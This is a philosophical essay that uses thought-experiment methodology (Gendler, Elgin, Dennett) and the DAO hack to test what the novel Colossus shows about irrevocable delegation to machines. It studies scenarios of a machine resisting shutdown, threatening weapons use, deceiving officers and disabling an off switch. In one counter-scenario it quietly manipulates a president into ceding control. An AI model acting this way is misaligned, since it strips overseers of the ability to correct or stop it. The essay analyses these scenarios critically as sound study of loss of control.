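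The concrete description of Colossus sets off a response that readers have developed by dealing with people. If asked in the abstract how an automatic missile system would react to a lost connection, most readers may give a worse answer, or none, but they are less likely to answer as if the system were a person. In *Intuition, Imagination, and Philosophical Methodology*, Gendler uses the word *alief* for automatic reactions that can persist when a person believes something else. Someone on a glass walkway over a canyon may be certain that it will hold her and still tremble. In the same way, a reader can believe that Colossus feels nothing and still react to it as a tyrant.

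A careful reader might try to correct for this by concentrating. Stuart (2019), in *Towards a dual process epistemology of imagination*, distinguishes unconscious, effortless imagining from conscious, controlled imagining. She could use the controlled kind to stipulate that Colossus has a task and nothing else. This works for short stretches, and it is how she can see that a machine with a task has a reason to want its link back. But it is tiring over a whole novel, and stipulating what the machine lacks doesn't tell her what it would do.

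Looking harder at the image won't necessarily help either. Gendler cites the psychologist Daniel Reisberg, who with Deborah Chambers briefly showed people a drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, then asked them to find the other animal in their mental image of it. Nobody could, but they all succeeded after drawing the image on paper and looking at the drawing. Later experimenters found that some people can find the other animal in their mental image if given hints. A mental image seems to come with an interpretation, so someone who has pictured Colossus as a jealous ruler will probably find only a jealous ruler when she inspects the image.

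The same events also fit a less human interpretation. Kupri understood Guardian better than anyone and was one of the few people who might have been able to interfere with it, so a machine could remove him for the same reason a technician removes a faulty part. It could destroy Los Angeles to keep its threats believable. The two interpretations lead to different expectations about the next machine. An angry ruler may calm down or respond to flattery. A machine that only calculates would do neither, but it might also have no interest in humiliating anyone.

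Because readers judge Jones's machine by how people behave, they would find it equally convincing whether real machines in Colossus's position would act like jealous rulers or quite differently. Their conviction is about equally probable in both cases, so the likelihood ratio is close to one, and the conviction should hardly change their credence in the conditional claim.

Modern readers, unlike readers in 1966, have talked to computers. This has mostly given them practice at conversation and taught them little about how a machine with missiles would respond to a broken link. A chatbot that writes like a person may also make the habit of imagining a human mind in the machine harder to break.

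### Splitting a person in two

Gendler has a more general worry about cases like this, which goes back to her doctoral dissertation, *Imaginary Exceptions* (1996), where she argued that the powers and limits of thought experiments have the same source. Thought experiments teach people by forcing them to make sense of exceptional cases, which people are not always good at judging.

Her main examples concern personal identity, the question of what makes someone the same person over time. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined surgeons putting each half of a man's brain into a new body. Both people who wake up have his memories and character. He can't be identical to both, since they are two people, and there is no reason to say he is one rather than the other. But it seems wrong to say that what happens to him is as bad as death. Parfit concluded that identity is not what matters when people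 care about their own survival.

In *Personal identity and thought-experiments* (2002), Gendler replies that judgements about imaginary cases are likely to be unreliable when the cases separate things that normally go together. In real life, only one person will have your memories and character tomorrow, and that person is you. People learned to worry about their own futures in a world where this always held. Parfit asks them to set that fact aside while still relying on the worry. Gendler can accept that it would be reasonable for the man to care about both people who wake up, but she denies that this shows what matters in ordinary lives, where nobody divides.

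A foam boulder on a film set is a simpler example of the same mistake. People who try to lift it brace for a heavy load, because large rocks have always been heavy. Bracing is usually a good habit, and it feels the same on the film set even though the boulder is light.

Gendler's earlier paper on the subject argued that the way people use concepts leads them to make mistakes about hypothetical cases. *Gendler on Why We Can't Trust Thought Experiments on Personal Identity* explains her argument that in everyday life people don't decide whether someone is the same person by applying the conditions that strictly define sameness, which does no harm in actual cases. The paper also argues that Gendler mishandles her central example, which would weaken her argument about persons. The general point about habits and exceptions doesn't depend on that example.

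One way to expose the unreliability is to describe the same case in two ways. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a case in which two people seem to swap bodies. When it is told from the outside, as a story about persons A and B, most people say that each person goes where his memories go. Williams then told it from the inside. Someone says that he will torture you tomorrow, but will first replace your memories with another person's. You would still be afraid, which suggests that you expect to stay with your body. Ninan (2021) lists Gendler among those who concluded that such judgements are unreliable, though others wonder whether there is any fact about who is who.

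A reader can do the same with Colossus by telling one event in two ways. In the version told from the inside, you are alone in a mountain, you have found the only other mind like yours, and frightened creatures who think very slowly have cut you off from it. Most people would expect you to do something drastic. In the version told from the outside, a program that monitors missiles has lost a data connection, and most people would expect an error message. Unlike in the body swap, there is surely a fact about what a particular machine would do next. Since the two versions lead to opposite predictions, at least one prediction comes from the telling, and the reader can't tell which by imagining the scene again.

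### Intelligence without human motives

Some philosophers would reject the whole scenario. Brown and Fehige recount in their encyclopedia entry that Kathleen Wilkes wanted philosophers to use "science fact rather than science fiction" and ruled out any thought experiment that treats computers as persons. Brown and Fehige think this is too strict. Physicists learn something by asking whether stars would have formed if gravity had weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, although that would break a law of nature. *Thought Experiments in Personal Identity* (2017) also defends such cases against Wilkes, using the mental-model account.

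The gravity example is a good reply to Wilkes, but it doesn't help readers of *Colossus* much. Physicists can calculate what stars would do by changing one term in an equation, so they don't have to rely on intuition. Nobody has an equation for minds that would let us set human motives to zero and calculate what the remaining intelligence would do.

A mind like Colossus may be one of Gendler's exceptional cases. Everyone whom readers have known to plan, argue and bargain has also had a body, got tired, feared death and cared what at least a few others thought. The President chooses the machine because it lacks emotion, so the novel separates planning from feeling, which is the kind of separation Gendler warns about. The words used to describe the machine raise a similar problem. The philosopher W. V. Quine doubted that "words have some logical force beyond what our past needs have invested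 them with", and the past needs behind "want", "threaten" and "refuse" were nearly all needs to talk about people and animals.

The match is imperfect because Parfit asks for a verdict on what matters, whereas a reader of *Colossus* is trying to predict an event, and predictions can turn out right or wrong in a way that verdicts about divided men can't. People also have some experience of intelligence without ordinary human feelings. Chess programs defend their kings without being afraid. Large bureaucracies pursue targets that none of their staff care about, and sometimes do harm as a result. This experience is some evidence, and it suggests a machine that does what its task rewards rather than one that gets jealous. But no chess program has ever had a motive to go outside the game, and a bureaucracy consists of people who can refuse an order, so neither is a good guide to the part of the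 novel that is frightening.

Gendler's warning therefore seems to apply to what Colossus would do with its weapons, but not to why it wants the link, which follows from its having a task. Readers have no record of success in imagining whether anything would stop it from killing people to get the link back.

When intuitions are unreliable, the feeling that no machine would really do such a thing is as doubtful as the feeling that one would. The President, for example, believes that a leader without emotions would be safe, because he has seen fear and anger lead to bad decisions. But the people he has known who felt fear and anger also felt pity and a horror of killing. He has never met anyone who lacked all of these emotions, and he assumes that only the loss of the bad ones will make a difference.

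## Asking what the novel is an example of: Elgin's account

Someone who can't reliably imagine what Colossus would do next may still learn from the novel if it draws her attention to a feature that real systems share with Colossus. Catherine Elgin thinks fiction mostly teaches in this way. She compares a novel to a fabric sample, which is neither true nor false but still helps people choose a sofa. On her account, a reader should ask what *Colossus* is an example of, and then look for other examples outside the novel.

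### Goodman's swatch

The comparison comes from Nelson Goodman, an American philosopher who set out a theory of symbols in *Languages of Art* (1968). A tailor's swatch of herringbone tweed has a certain pattern, colour and weave. It also refers to them, because tailors and customers use it to stand for them. Goodman calls having a feature and referring to it *exemplification*. The swatch also has features that it doesn't exemplify, such as its small size. In *Ways of Worldmaking* (1978), he illustrated this difference with the story of Mrs Tricias, who chose furniture fabric from a sample book and insisted that the material be exactly like the sample. The shop sent her several hundred two-inch by three-inch pieces with zigzag edges.

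Elgin (1993), in *Understanding*, argues that experiments and works of art do what the swatch does. Any torch beam travels at the constant speed of light, but nobody can discover this by looking at a torch. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley compared how long light took to travel equal distances in different directions, and did not find the difference they expected. Their experiment exemplifies the constant speed, which the torch beam merely has. Similarly, every oil painting contains sticky paint, but Jackson Pollock's *Number One*, with its drips and clots, draws attention to the stickiness. People need what Elgin calls a "telling instance", and being obvious isn't enough to make something one. A tin of paint spilled on a rug shows how paint flows at least as clearly as a Pollock does, but nobody uses the mess to refer to anything.

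Once people have noticed a feature in a sample, they can *project* it, which means looking for it in further cases. A customer projects the pattern of a swatch onto the whole roll of cloth. Elgin applies this to Ibsen's play *A Doll's House* (1879), which exemplifies how marriage could trap a comfortable middle-class wife. Betty Friedan described the same predicament in *The Feminine Mystique* more than eighty years later, and critics doubted that it was as painful as she claimed. Elgin thinks Ibsen had already answered them. She may be giving the play too much credit, since a critic who doubted Friedan's interviews would hardly have trusted an invented wife. But someone who had seen the play would have known what to look for in the marriages around her.

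### Useful falsehoods

Elgin doesn't think it matters that Nora, the wife in Ibsen's play, never existed. She calls a helpful untruth a *felicitous falsehood*. In an essay on representation in art and science, she explains that a sample exemplifies only some of its features, so it can differ from what it stands for in all the others without misleading anyone. *Understanding* (2026), a paper on automation and safety, uses the idea of felicitous falsehoods to explain how models can improve people's understanding by simplifying the right things.

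Her best illustration is a computer simulation of a metal at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. The computer has to be warm to run, but nobody objects, because the simulation exemplifies what happens to electrical resistance in the cold, not the temperature of the computer. It shows how resistance depends on temperature without showing that anyone has ever reached absolute zero.

Elgin applied this to novels in *Fiction as Thought Experiment* (2014). Murphy (2020), in *The Aesthetic and Literary Qualities of Scientific Thought Experiments*, quotes her as saying that a work of fiction "selects and isolates", which makes patterns hidden in everyday life stand out. Murphy also cites the philosopher Ross Cameron's point that a realistic novel about a totalitarian country has to include that country's history, while Orwell, in *1984*, could invent a state with little in it except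 totalitarianism.

Jones made a similar simplification. His President gives up control of every missile at once, on a particular day, by a decision that everyone knows is final. Real institutions more often lose control of a system gradually, as the people who understood the old arrangements retire and other systems come to depend on the new one. Nobody can say afterwards on which day it became too late. The scene in *Colossus* is false in this respect, but the falsehood is useful because it lets a reader see the whole loss at once.

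### Understanding and knowledge

Philosophers have traditionally analysed knowledge as justified true belief. Someone knows that the war ended in 1945 if it did, she believes it, and she has good reason to. Elgin points out that if people only wanted more such beliefs, they would do best to collect dull ones, such as that there have been black dogs, or to continue the multiplication tables. Scientists instead take risks on bold hypotheses because they want to *understand* their subject. For Elgin, understanding involves seeing how things fit together and being able to use that insight. A mechanic understands carburettors even if he can't put his understanding into words.

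In *The Forever War*, Wiltsche (2019) gives a way to tell understanding from knowledge. A student can memorise the equations of special relativity and get correct answers without understanding them. She understands them only if she can use them in a new way, such as applying them to an unfamiliar case or finding a mistake in her own working. Wiltsche finds it odd to say that *1984* taught him truths about the physical world, but he thinks it may help him understand how a corrupted press serves a dictator.

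He also distinguishes thought experiments in physics, which help people understand the physics, from science fiction novels, which help them understand what it would mean to live with it. Einstein imagined a train to explain why two observers can disagree about whether two flashes of light were simultaneous. In Joe Haldeman's novel *The Forever War*, soldiers experience the effects of the same theory when they come home from short campaigns to find that everyone they knew has aged or died. *Colossus* is like Haldeman's novel. It can help a reader understand Forbin's position as the man who built a machine he can no longer correct, but it won't help her understand computers.

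A novel can add to a reader's understanding without adding to her knowledge. A reader of *Colossus* already knew that people can't repair a machine nobody can touch, and the book won't make her any surer of it. But she may have gained the habit of asking who could undo a new treaty or payment system, and how. A habit is neither true nor false, so it has no credence or likelihood ratio. It will affect her credences later if she asks the question and gets an answer.

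### The procedure

Elgin doesn't offer a recipe, but her account suggests how to read a novel for this purpose:

1. Name the feature that the story exemplifies.
2. Strip away the features that it merely has.
3. Find real systems that share the exemplified feature.
4. Check that the lesson drawn from the story holds for them.

In the first step, the reader can't settle what the novel exemplifies by asking what its author intended. Elgin notes that Van Gogh meant his painting of his bedroom to exemplify rest, but that it exemplifies feverish agitation. Michelson and Morley meant to measure the Earth's motion through the ether, a substance that physicists thought carried light, but their experiment came to exemplify the ether's absence. *Literary Devices of Conveying Knowledge* distinguishes marked examples, which a speaker introduces as examples, from unmarked ones, in which a whole plot or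 character is an example of something and the reader has to notice. *Colossus* is unmarked, and the best sign that a feature matters is how much of the plot depends on it.

By that standard, a good candidate is *an irreversible decision to delegate*. Someone hands a power to a person, an institution or a machine, and in doing so gives up the ability to take it back. Everything the characters try afterwards fails partly for this reason.

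The mountain, the date and the name of the country are incidental, like the zigzag edges on Mrs Tricias's samples. A reader who expected the next dangerous machine to be inside a mountain would be making the same mistake as the shop. The definition of the feature doesn't mention missiles or computers, so the real cases need not involve them.

The reader also needs to state the lesson before she begins the search, or she will be tempted to adjust it to fit whatever she finds. Forbin discovers what Colossus can do only after nobody can change it. So the lesson is that when a decision can't be reversed, people can't correct the mistakes they later discover in it.

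### A fund that nobody could edit

In the spring of 2016, thousands of people invested in The DAO, a fund that ran on Ethereum, a network of computers that keeps a shared record of payments and programs. They put in about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, then worth about $150 million. A program, rather than a manager, held the money and paid it out according to the investors' votes and a set of rules that nobody could edit, including the programmers who wrote them. The fund's website praised "the steadfast iron will of unstoppable code", and Jones's President likes Colossus for similar reasons.

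Researchers pointed out flaws in the program before the fundraising had finished. On 3 June one of its authors proposed that the investors approve no projects until the flaws were fixed. But the authors couldn't just correct the code, so they had to persuade investors to vote to move the money to a new program, and a vote took at least two weeks.

On 17 June an unknown person began to empty the fund. The program paid out money before it reduced the recorded balance, so someone who asked again in the meantime could withdraw the same money many times. The thief took about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the total. According to a 2017 report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, one of the program's rules then stopped the thief from moving the money for 27 days.

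In July, a majority of the people who ran Ethereum used the delay to overrule the program. They installed new software that moved the money to an account from which investors could reclaim it. A minority refused, because they thought the point of such a program was that nobody could overrule it. They kept the old record going as a separate currency, Ethereum Classic.

The lesson from *Colossus* holds here. Experts knew about the flaws for weeks and had every reason to fix them, but could not do so in time because the investors had wanted a program that nobody could interfere with. The lesson also holds without a hostile machine, since the code had no aims and resisted no one, and the thief was presumably human. Irreversibility made an ordinary programming mistake expensive, which suggests that people should worry about irrevocable hand-overs even when the machine itself does not worry them.

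Other cases narrow the lesson. Lawyers set up irrevocable trusts every day, in which someone permanently signs property over to trustees, and most of these presumably do what the owner wanted. Making a decision irreversible does harm only by keeping people from correcting mistakes, so it does the most harm where mistakes are likely and hard to foresee, as they are with a new kind of machine.

The DAO also shows that a decision can be irreversible for some people and not for others. No investor could edit the program, but the people who ran the computers it depended on could agree to replace the ledger. Forbin has no such people to call on, and even if he did, Los Angeles would be harder to restore than a ledger. So a reader who has worked through this case might ask who runs the layer below any "irrevocable" system, which is a better question than any the novel prompts by itself.

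The DAO supports the conditional claim less than it might seem to. It shows that irrevocable delegation preserves errors, but not that a machine in sole control would use its weapons to stay on. The novel combines irrevocable delegation with a machine that defends itself, while the DAO has only the first. Evidence for the second would have to come from machines that pursue goals, which hardly existed in 1966.

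### Can a fictional machine have a feature?

The definition creates a problem for fiction. A swatch can exemplify tweed only because it is made of tweed. Colossus doesn't exist, so nobody has ever delegated anything to it, and it can't exemplify irrevocable delegation.

Elgin replies that an object that has a feature metaphorically still really has it. The picture of a mother in Picasso's *Guernica* doesn't grieve, because it is paint, but it exemplifies grief. Physicists likewise speak metaphorically when they describe a simulation as being at absolute zero, since nothing in the computer is cold.

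The reply works for what the word "exemplify" means, but the simulation has an advantage over the novel. Its programmers used equations for electron behavior that other physicists had tested on real metals. Elgin accepts that a thought experiment succeeds only if its background assumptions are accurate, and that nobody should trust a simulation that omits a factor that affects resistance. Jones had no tested account of machines like Colossus to draw on, and a novelist can make anything happen metaphorically, including a motor that powers itself.

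Elgin also praises fiction because novelists, who don't have to keep to the facts, can "separate constant companions". In *War and Peace*, for example, Pierre Bezukhov sincerely resolves to reform but never gets round to it. Readers might have thought that a sincere resolution always shows in behaviour, and Pierre convinces them that it need not. Gendler, however, thinks people's judgement is least reliable when a story separates things that normally go together.

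They can both be right, because readers are better placed to judge Pierre than Colossus. Most have made resolutions and broken them, so they recognise Pierre as soon as Tolstoy describes him, but they have no such experience of anything like Colossus. A novel can exemplify a feature well when readers have met it before without noticing it, such as a boss making a decision final to avoid further argument. It does much worse with a feature they have never met.

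The reader can avoid the difficulty with irrevocable delegation, because the DAO literally had that feature. Once she has found this real case, she no longer needs the fictional one to have it.

### McComb's objection

Elgin applies exemplification to both novels and thought experiments, so she doesn't need to claim that novels are thought experiments. McComb argues that she still has to treat the two alike, and that people who do so "risk losing" their grip on literature as they ordinarily read it. He compares this to treating chess bishops as draughts pieces. Both move diagonally, but a player who allowed a bishop only the moves of a draughts piece would no longer be playing chess.

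One of McComb's examples is Syme, the clever official in *1984* who is compiling a dictionary of Newspeak, the state's shrunken language. On Elgin's account, Syme's job exemplifies how limiting people's words limits their thoughts. But Winston also realises that the Party will kill Syme because he sees too clearly, and readers feel this as a tragedy. In a thought experiment, feelings and mental pictures are only means to a conclusion, but readers of a novel also value them for their own sake. McComb thinks Elgin's account leaves this out. He also stresses that readers have more freedom to interpret novels than thought experiments, and that novels are so complex that they are hard to hold in mind or even summarise.

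Murphy thinks critics of this kind exaggerate how fixed thought experiments are. Newton imagined a bucket of water spinning in an otherwise empty universe and concluded that absolute space exists. Mach considered the same bucket and concluded only that the water's surface curves when it turns relative to the Earth and the stars. Murphy also suggests choosing better examples than Tolstoy. In *Machine of Death*, a 2010 collection, every story starts from a device that can tell from a blood sample how a person will die. Stories like these, and *Colossus*, are much closer to thought experiments than Tolstoy's novels are.

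McComb objects that using *1984* to understand politics isn't ordinary reading. He doesn't deny that people can and should use the novel this way, or that Elgin's account explains how they do it. His objection needn't concern anyone who only wants to learn about irrevocable decisions from a novel.

The complexity he describes does cause a problem for Elgin, though. A novel has hundreds of features that a reader could care about, while a swatch has only a few that could matter to a customer. The customer also knows from the customs of the shop which ones they are. Elgin admits that interpretation outside such customs "proceeds without rules", though she denies that it is arbitrary. Readers who disagree about what *Colossus* exemplifies can all cite passages. The fixed lesson and the search for real cases help because they make it possible for a reader to be wrong.

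### Vivid and misleading novels

A novel can exemplify a feature as vividly when its lesson is false as when it is true. Banks's kindly Minds, for instance, are at least as memorable as Colossus.

Elgin sees the problem. Her examples are cowboy films, which exemplify a world of pure good and pure evil, and the fuel economy figures that car makers get on the test track. She answers that people test a sample by projecting it. Repeating an experiment in the same way guards against carelessness and fraud but not against a misleading result. A better check keeps the exemplified feature and varies everything else, as when we go from a missile computer to an investment fund. She adds that even a failed projection can teach people something. A driver whose car never matches the advertised figure learns about road conditions and advertising.

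*Understanding* reports another defence from Elgin's work, that a wrong account is hard to keep coherent because the person who holds it has to ignore many things she would normally consider. This is a much weaker safeguard in fiction, since a novelist can leave out whatever would cause trouble. Jones never has to explain why no engineer argued successfully for an off switch. Elgin's requirement that exemplification connect an account to the world is the better protection. For a novel, that means finding real instances outside the book.

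### What a sample leaves out

A swatch shows a customer what herringbone is like, but not how much of it the mill has woven or how many people will buy it next year. Similarly, *Colossus* can make irrevocable delegation easy to recognise without indicating how often it happens. The forecast claim is about how often, or at least whether, something will happen, so the fact that the novel exemplifies irrevocable delegation is no reason to think the claim more likely to be true.

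*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about speculative fiction in general. It uses the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's distinction between the context of discovery, which concerns how people arrive at a hypothesis, and the context of justification, which concerns how they support it. It places fiction "entirely" in the context of discovery. That seems slightly too strict for the possibility claim, because imagining a case can be part of the support for it, but it is right about forecasts.

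To make a forecast, a reader would have to count the occasions on which a government or a company gave up a power it could not take back, and the occasions on which someone proposed this and others refused. Having read *Colossus*, she would probably be quicker to spot cases such as the DAO, but the novel itself would not count as one.

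## Changing the details to see whether the lesson survives: Dennett's test

Elgin leaves readers to decide what *Colossus* exemplifies, and a reader who settled on irrevocable delegation could have picked the wrong feature. To check, Daniel Dennett recommends changing the details of the story one at a time and seeing whether you still draw the same conclusion. If the conclusion disappears when you change a detail that looked trivial, that detail was probably producing it.

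### The Chinese room

Dennett came to this idea while arguing with the philosopher John Searle about whether a computer could have a mind. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) attacked what he called "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program would literally understand things. He imagined himself locked in a room with a stock of Chinese symbols and a book of rules in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. Searle can't read them, but the rules tell him which symbols to pass back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He does everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he doesn't understand Chinese, so he concludes that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

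Many critics replied that Searle is only one part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that the whole system was inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

Dennett (1980), in *The milk of human intentionality*, called Searle's Chinese room an *intuition pump*, a device for persuading people by telling them variations on a basic story. He thought Searle had won people over with a misleading presentation. A program that could converse in Chinese would be enormous, but readers who picture a man shuffling scraps of paper imagine something much smaller.

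### Good pumps and boom crutches

Dennett used intuition pumps himself, but he is partly to blame for many people thinking the term is an insult. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), he described the Chinese room as "just an intuition pump", and he told the interviewer in Brockman's *Intuition Pumps* (1996) that his first use of the term was derogatory. But *The Art and Science of Intuition Pumping*, an essay on the term's history, quotes his 1980 reply to Searle, where he wrote that he would be the last to disparage intuition pumps and that he loved to use them. He objected to how Searle used this one, though he did think at the time that intuition pumps were mostly good for persuading people of what the storyteller already believed.

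Dennett gave intuition pumps more credit in *Elbow Room* (1984), a book about free will. He thought a good one directs attention to the important features of a problem and away from details that are hard to follow. But the simplification may itself produce the intuition. One of his examples is a wasp that drags a paralysed cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside to check for trouble. If someone moves the cricket a few inches, she drags it back and checks the burrow again, reportedly dozens of times. People who hear this may start to wonder whether they are only more complicated wasps. But the wasp seems unfree largely because she doesn't notice the repetition, and people usually do notice.

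By 2013, in *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*, Dennett was calling intuition pumps tools for discovery as well as persuasion. He wrote that some are excellent, some dubious and only a few "downright deceptive". He thought even a dubious one can be useful, because asking why it fails to convince may expose a bad assumption. Plato's cave and Descartes's evil demon are intuition pumps by his definition, and he thought philosophy students remember such stories long after forgetting the arguments around them.

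Dennett calls the deceptive tools *boom crutches* because they seem to support a person's thinking and then, as he explains in *An Introduction to Intuition Pumps*, "explode in your face". Tufts Now's *A Thinker's Tool Box* lists some of these tricks. One is "Occam's broom", which sweeps inconvenient facts under the rug. Another uses the word "rather" to slip a false choice past the reader. Someone might say of *Colossus* that the computer did not malfunction, but rather became intelligent. This is a false choice because a defence computer that acquires an ability its builders never intended has malfunctioned, even if it has also become intelligent.

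### Turning the knobs

Dennett credits the test to Douglas Hofstadter, with whom he edited the anthology *The Mind's I* (1981). Hofstadter's advice was to treat an intuition pump like an unfamiliar gadget and "twiddle all the knobs" to see what makes it work. The chapter *Minds, Brains and Programs* in that anthology reprints Searle's article with a commentary that finds five knobs on the Chinese room:

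- what the system is made of, such as paper, water pipes or neurons
- how finely it imitates a brain
- how big it is
- what sort of creature does the work inside it
- how fast that creature works

In Searle's thought experiment, the simulation is made of paper, imitates the mind only coarsely and fills a room, and a man runs it at one operation every few seconds. The philosopher John Haugeland changed these details. He imagined a woman whose brain cells can no longer pass signals to each other. A tiny, extremely fast demon runs around inside her head and stimulates each cell at the moment a signal should have reached it. She talks and behaves exactly as before.

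People ask the man in Searle's room whether he understands, but in Haugeland's story nearly everyone would ask the woman and ignore the demon. Searle did too, and said that her neurons still had the right powers and only needed some help. The commentary then enlarges her brain to the size of the Earth and slows the demon to human speed, which makes the set-up much more like Searle's. If it was right to listen to the woman when the demon was tiny, it is hard to see why the demon's size should matter.

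Hofstadter and Dennett had misquoted Searle's "bits of paper" as "a few slips of paper", and Searle complained that this was the opposite of what he meant. In a letter to The New York Review of Books in June 1982, Dennett apologised but said their argument did not depend on the error. He suggested replacing the bits of paper with the Library of Congress and its staff, which sounds much more like something that might understand Chinese. Searle replied that size was irrelevant, because even a system as big as the Library of Congress would have no way to attach meanings to its symbols.

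Searle's reply is fair, within limits. Changing a thought experiment's details can weaken an intuition without showing that the conclusion is false. Searle also argued, without relying on the room, that programs only manipulate symbols by their shape and that this can't produce meaning. Dennett accepts the general point about intuitions. He claims only that the Chinese room fails to prove that strong AI is impossible, not that the AI programs of the time understood anything.

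### Mary and the blue banana

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. One day she sees a ripe tomato. It seems obvious that she learns what red looks like. But she already knew all the physical facts, so Jackson concluded that some facts are not physical.

Dennett retold the story with one change. Mary's captors try to trick her by giving her a bright blue banana as her first coloured object. She tells them that bananas are yellow and this one is blue. She has already worked out exactly what effect each colour would have on her nervous system, so she recognises blue by its effects. Dennett wanted to show that people who find the original conclusion obvious haven't imagined what Jackson asked them to. Nobody can imagine knowing *every* physical fact about colour,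 so they imagine someone who knows a great deal. Dennett didn't claim that his version proves Mary would learn nothing.

The blue banana is what James Robert Brown, in *Counter Thought Experiments* (2007), calls a *counter thought experiment*. Brown and Fehige explain in their encyclopedia entry that this kind of criticism leaves the premises and the reasoning alone and disputes what would happen in the imagined case. Norton, who treats opposed thought experiments as opposed arguments, would presumably say that "Mary would learn something" is just another premise. Brown's distinction is still useful for a novel, since most of what a novelist supplies is an account of what happens. The second version need only be about as plausible as the original to leave the reader without good reason to rely on either.

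### A blue banana for *Colossus*

Jones tells his readers that Colossus and Guardian go beyond all human science soon after they start talking to each other. Most readers probably picture something like a very clever general. Suppose they instead imagine a machine as intelligent as Jones describes. When the leaders cut the link, Colossus makes no threats, because it understands the President well enough to know what works better. It tells him he was right to be careful. Over the following months, it gives him accurate reports on Soviet forces and occasionally mentions what it could have told him with Guardian's help. By spring he orders his staff to restore the link, thinking it was his own idea. Within a few years, without a missile being launched, he consults the machine on every decision and always takes its advice.

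This version seems at least as believable as Jones's, and the possibility claim still holds because the machine ends up in control. But it is a counterexample to the conditional claim, since a machine with sole and irrevocable control of a state's weapons never uses them. In Norton's terms, the weak point is the leverage premise, which looked like the best supported one. Readers can work out that the leaders would give in to missiles, but not that missiles are the *surest* way for the machine to get what it wants.

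Nobody can switch Colossus off, so it has time to charm people. This answers a defender of the conditional claim who might reply that a machine facing shutdown has no time for that. The better protected a machine is, the less it needs weapons to protect itself.

### Six settings of *Colossus*

Hofstadter's test changes the machine's situation, whereas the counter thought experiment changes what the machine does. Each row of the table below changes one detail of that situation and keeps the rest of Jones's story, including the machine's preference for using missiles over charming people.

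Each of the three claims needs a different question about the changed story. For the possibility claim, we ask whether it could still end with the machine in control. For the conditional claim, we ask whether the machine would still use the weapons to protect itself. This claim is only about machines with sole and irrevocable control, so a story without such a machine can't test it. For the forecast claim, we ask whether the changed story gives any reason to expect something like it in reality.

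| Setting in the novel | Changed to | Possibility claim | Conditional claim | Forecast claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus alone controls the missiles | Officers must approve every launch | Survives if it can deceive them | Not tested | No support |
| Nobody can switch it off | Forbin keeps a working switch | Survives if it can stop him using the switch | Not tested | No support |
| The country has a single machine | Three separately built machines divide the missiles | Survives if they cooperate | Unclear | No support |
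| It outgrows its builders in days | It takes ten years | Survives | Survives | No support |
| Its goal is to defend the country | Its goal is to keep the missiles in working order | Survives | Survives | No support |
| The same | Its goal is to obey the President, even if he orders it to shut down | Fails | Fails | No support |
| The builders miss the danger | They test it for ten years, then hand over anyway | Survives | Survives | No support |

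### Lesson and drama

The hand-over matters most. If officers had to approve each launch, Colossus could still invent a Soviet attack, since it presumably controls the sensors, but it would have to fool the officers, who could refuse. If Forbin had a switch, he would turn the machine off at its first open threat. It would need to hide its intentions until it had dealt with the switch, a much harder task than the one Jones gave it.

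A switch is only useful if someone dares to use it, though. Switching Colossus off while Guardian was still running would leave the country undefended against a machine of the same kind, so a President might well decide to put up with an unreliable Colossus.

The machine's goal is the most interesting detail to change because the result depends on how far the reader changes it. Replacing national defence with missile maintenance makes little difference because, as Omohundro argued, a machine needs to keep working to achieve almost anything. But a machine that puts obedience above everything else would accept being switched off. So the conditional claim needs the same proviso as the reconstruction of the plot, "unless its aims or design hold it back".

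The speed of the machine's rise mostly adds drama. Jones needs officials who have minutes to decide, but ten years' warning would not help Forbin if he still could not touch the machine. How fast the machine *operates* is a separate matter. Dennett points out in *Fast Thinking* that two machines could run the same program, one a million times slower than the other, and only the fast one could steer a body through the world. He compares the slow one to missile-defence software that is correct but runs a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything. A Colossus that slow could not catch the saboteurs, and its threats would be much less effective.

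Having several machines might or might not help. Colossus and Guardian joined forces even though enemies built them, but only because Jones wrote the story that way. The builders' vigilance matters before the hand-over but hardly at all afterwards, when Forbin's colleagues are very vigilant and still fail.

The forecast column never changes because the story only assumes the hand-over. The test even counts slightly against the forecast claim, because the two settings that matter most, sole control and the missing switch, are also the ones a cautious government would find easiest to avoid.

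### The tester's own intuitions

Every entry in the table is a judgement about an imaginary case, so the test uses intuitions to check an intuition. Hofstadter and Dennett admitted in *The Mind's I* that deciding which features of a story matter takes "delicate judgment". Real events can support some of these judgements. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. His case suggests that officers in the loop could stop a lying Colossus, though Milgram's experiments suggest that many would do as they were told. No similar events support the judgements about the machine, and readers' intuitions about unfamiliar minds are unreliable anyway.

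The tester also chooses the variants. Searle varied his own Chinese room by connecting the symbols to a robot's cameras and limbs, and by replacing the paper with water pipes and valves. Each time he concluded that nothing in the story understood Chinese. His variations kept readers' attention on the man doing the work, and it was his opponents who thought of changing that. A fair test of *Colossus* should therefore include some changes chosen by a person who disagrees with the tester.

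Changing one setting at a time misses the effects of combinations. Ten years' warning is useless to Forbin on its own, but it might save everyone if he also had a switch. Six settings with two positions each make 64 possible stories, and the table covers only a few of them.

A novel also has far more than six settings. The Chinese room takes a paragraph to describe, and its critics found about five settings to change. *Colossus* has 246 pages, and the table may leave out its most important setting, the existence of Guardian. If the Soviets had never built Guardian, Colossus would have had no other machine to ask for, the leaders would have had no link to cut, and Colossus might have guarded the country quietly for years. A reader who already believes the book is about weapons without an off switch may not think to change this.

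Changing the details too much can turn a thought experiment into a new one, and Brown and Fehige ask at what point this happens. If Colossus had a switch, a crew of officers and a duty to obey, it would be an ordinary military computer, and the story would no longer be evidence about machines like Jones's.

### What a pass is worth

If a reader's conclusion survives many changes to the story, she knows that it doesn't depend on incidental details, and she can name the features it does depend on. When she meets a real system, she can then ignore whether it is in a mountain or talks like a tyrant, and ask who can overrule it and what it was built to do.

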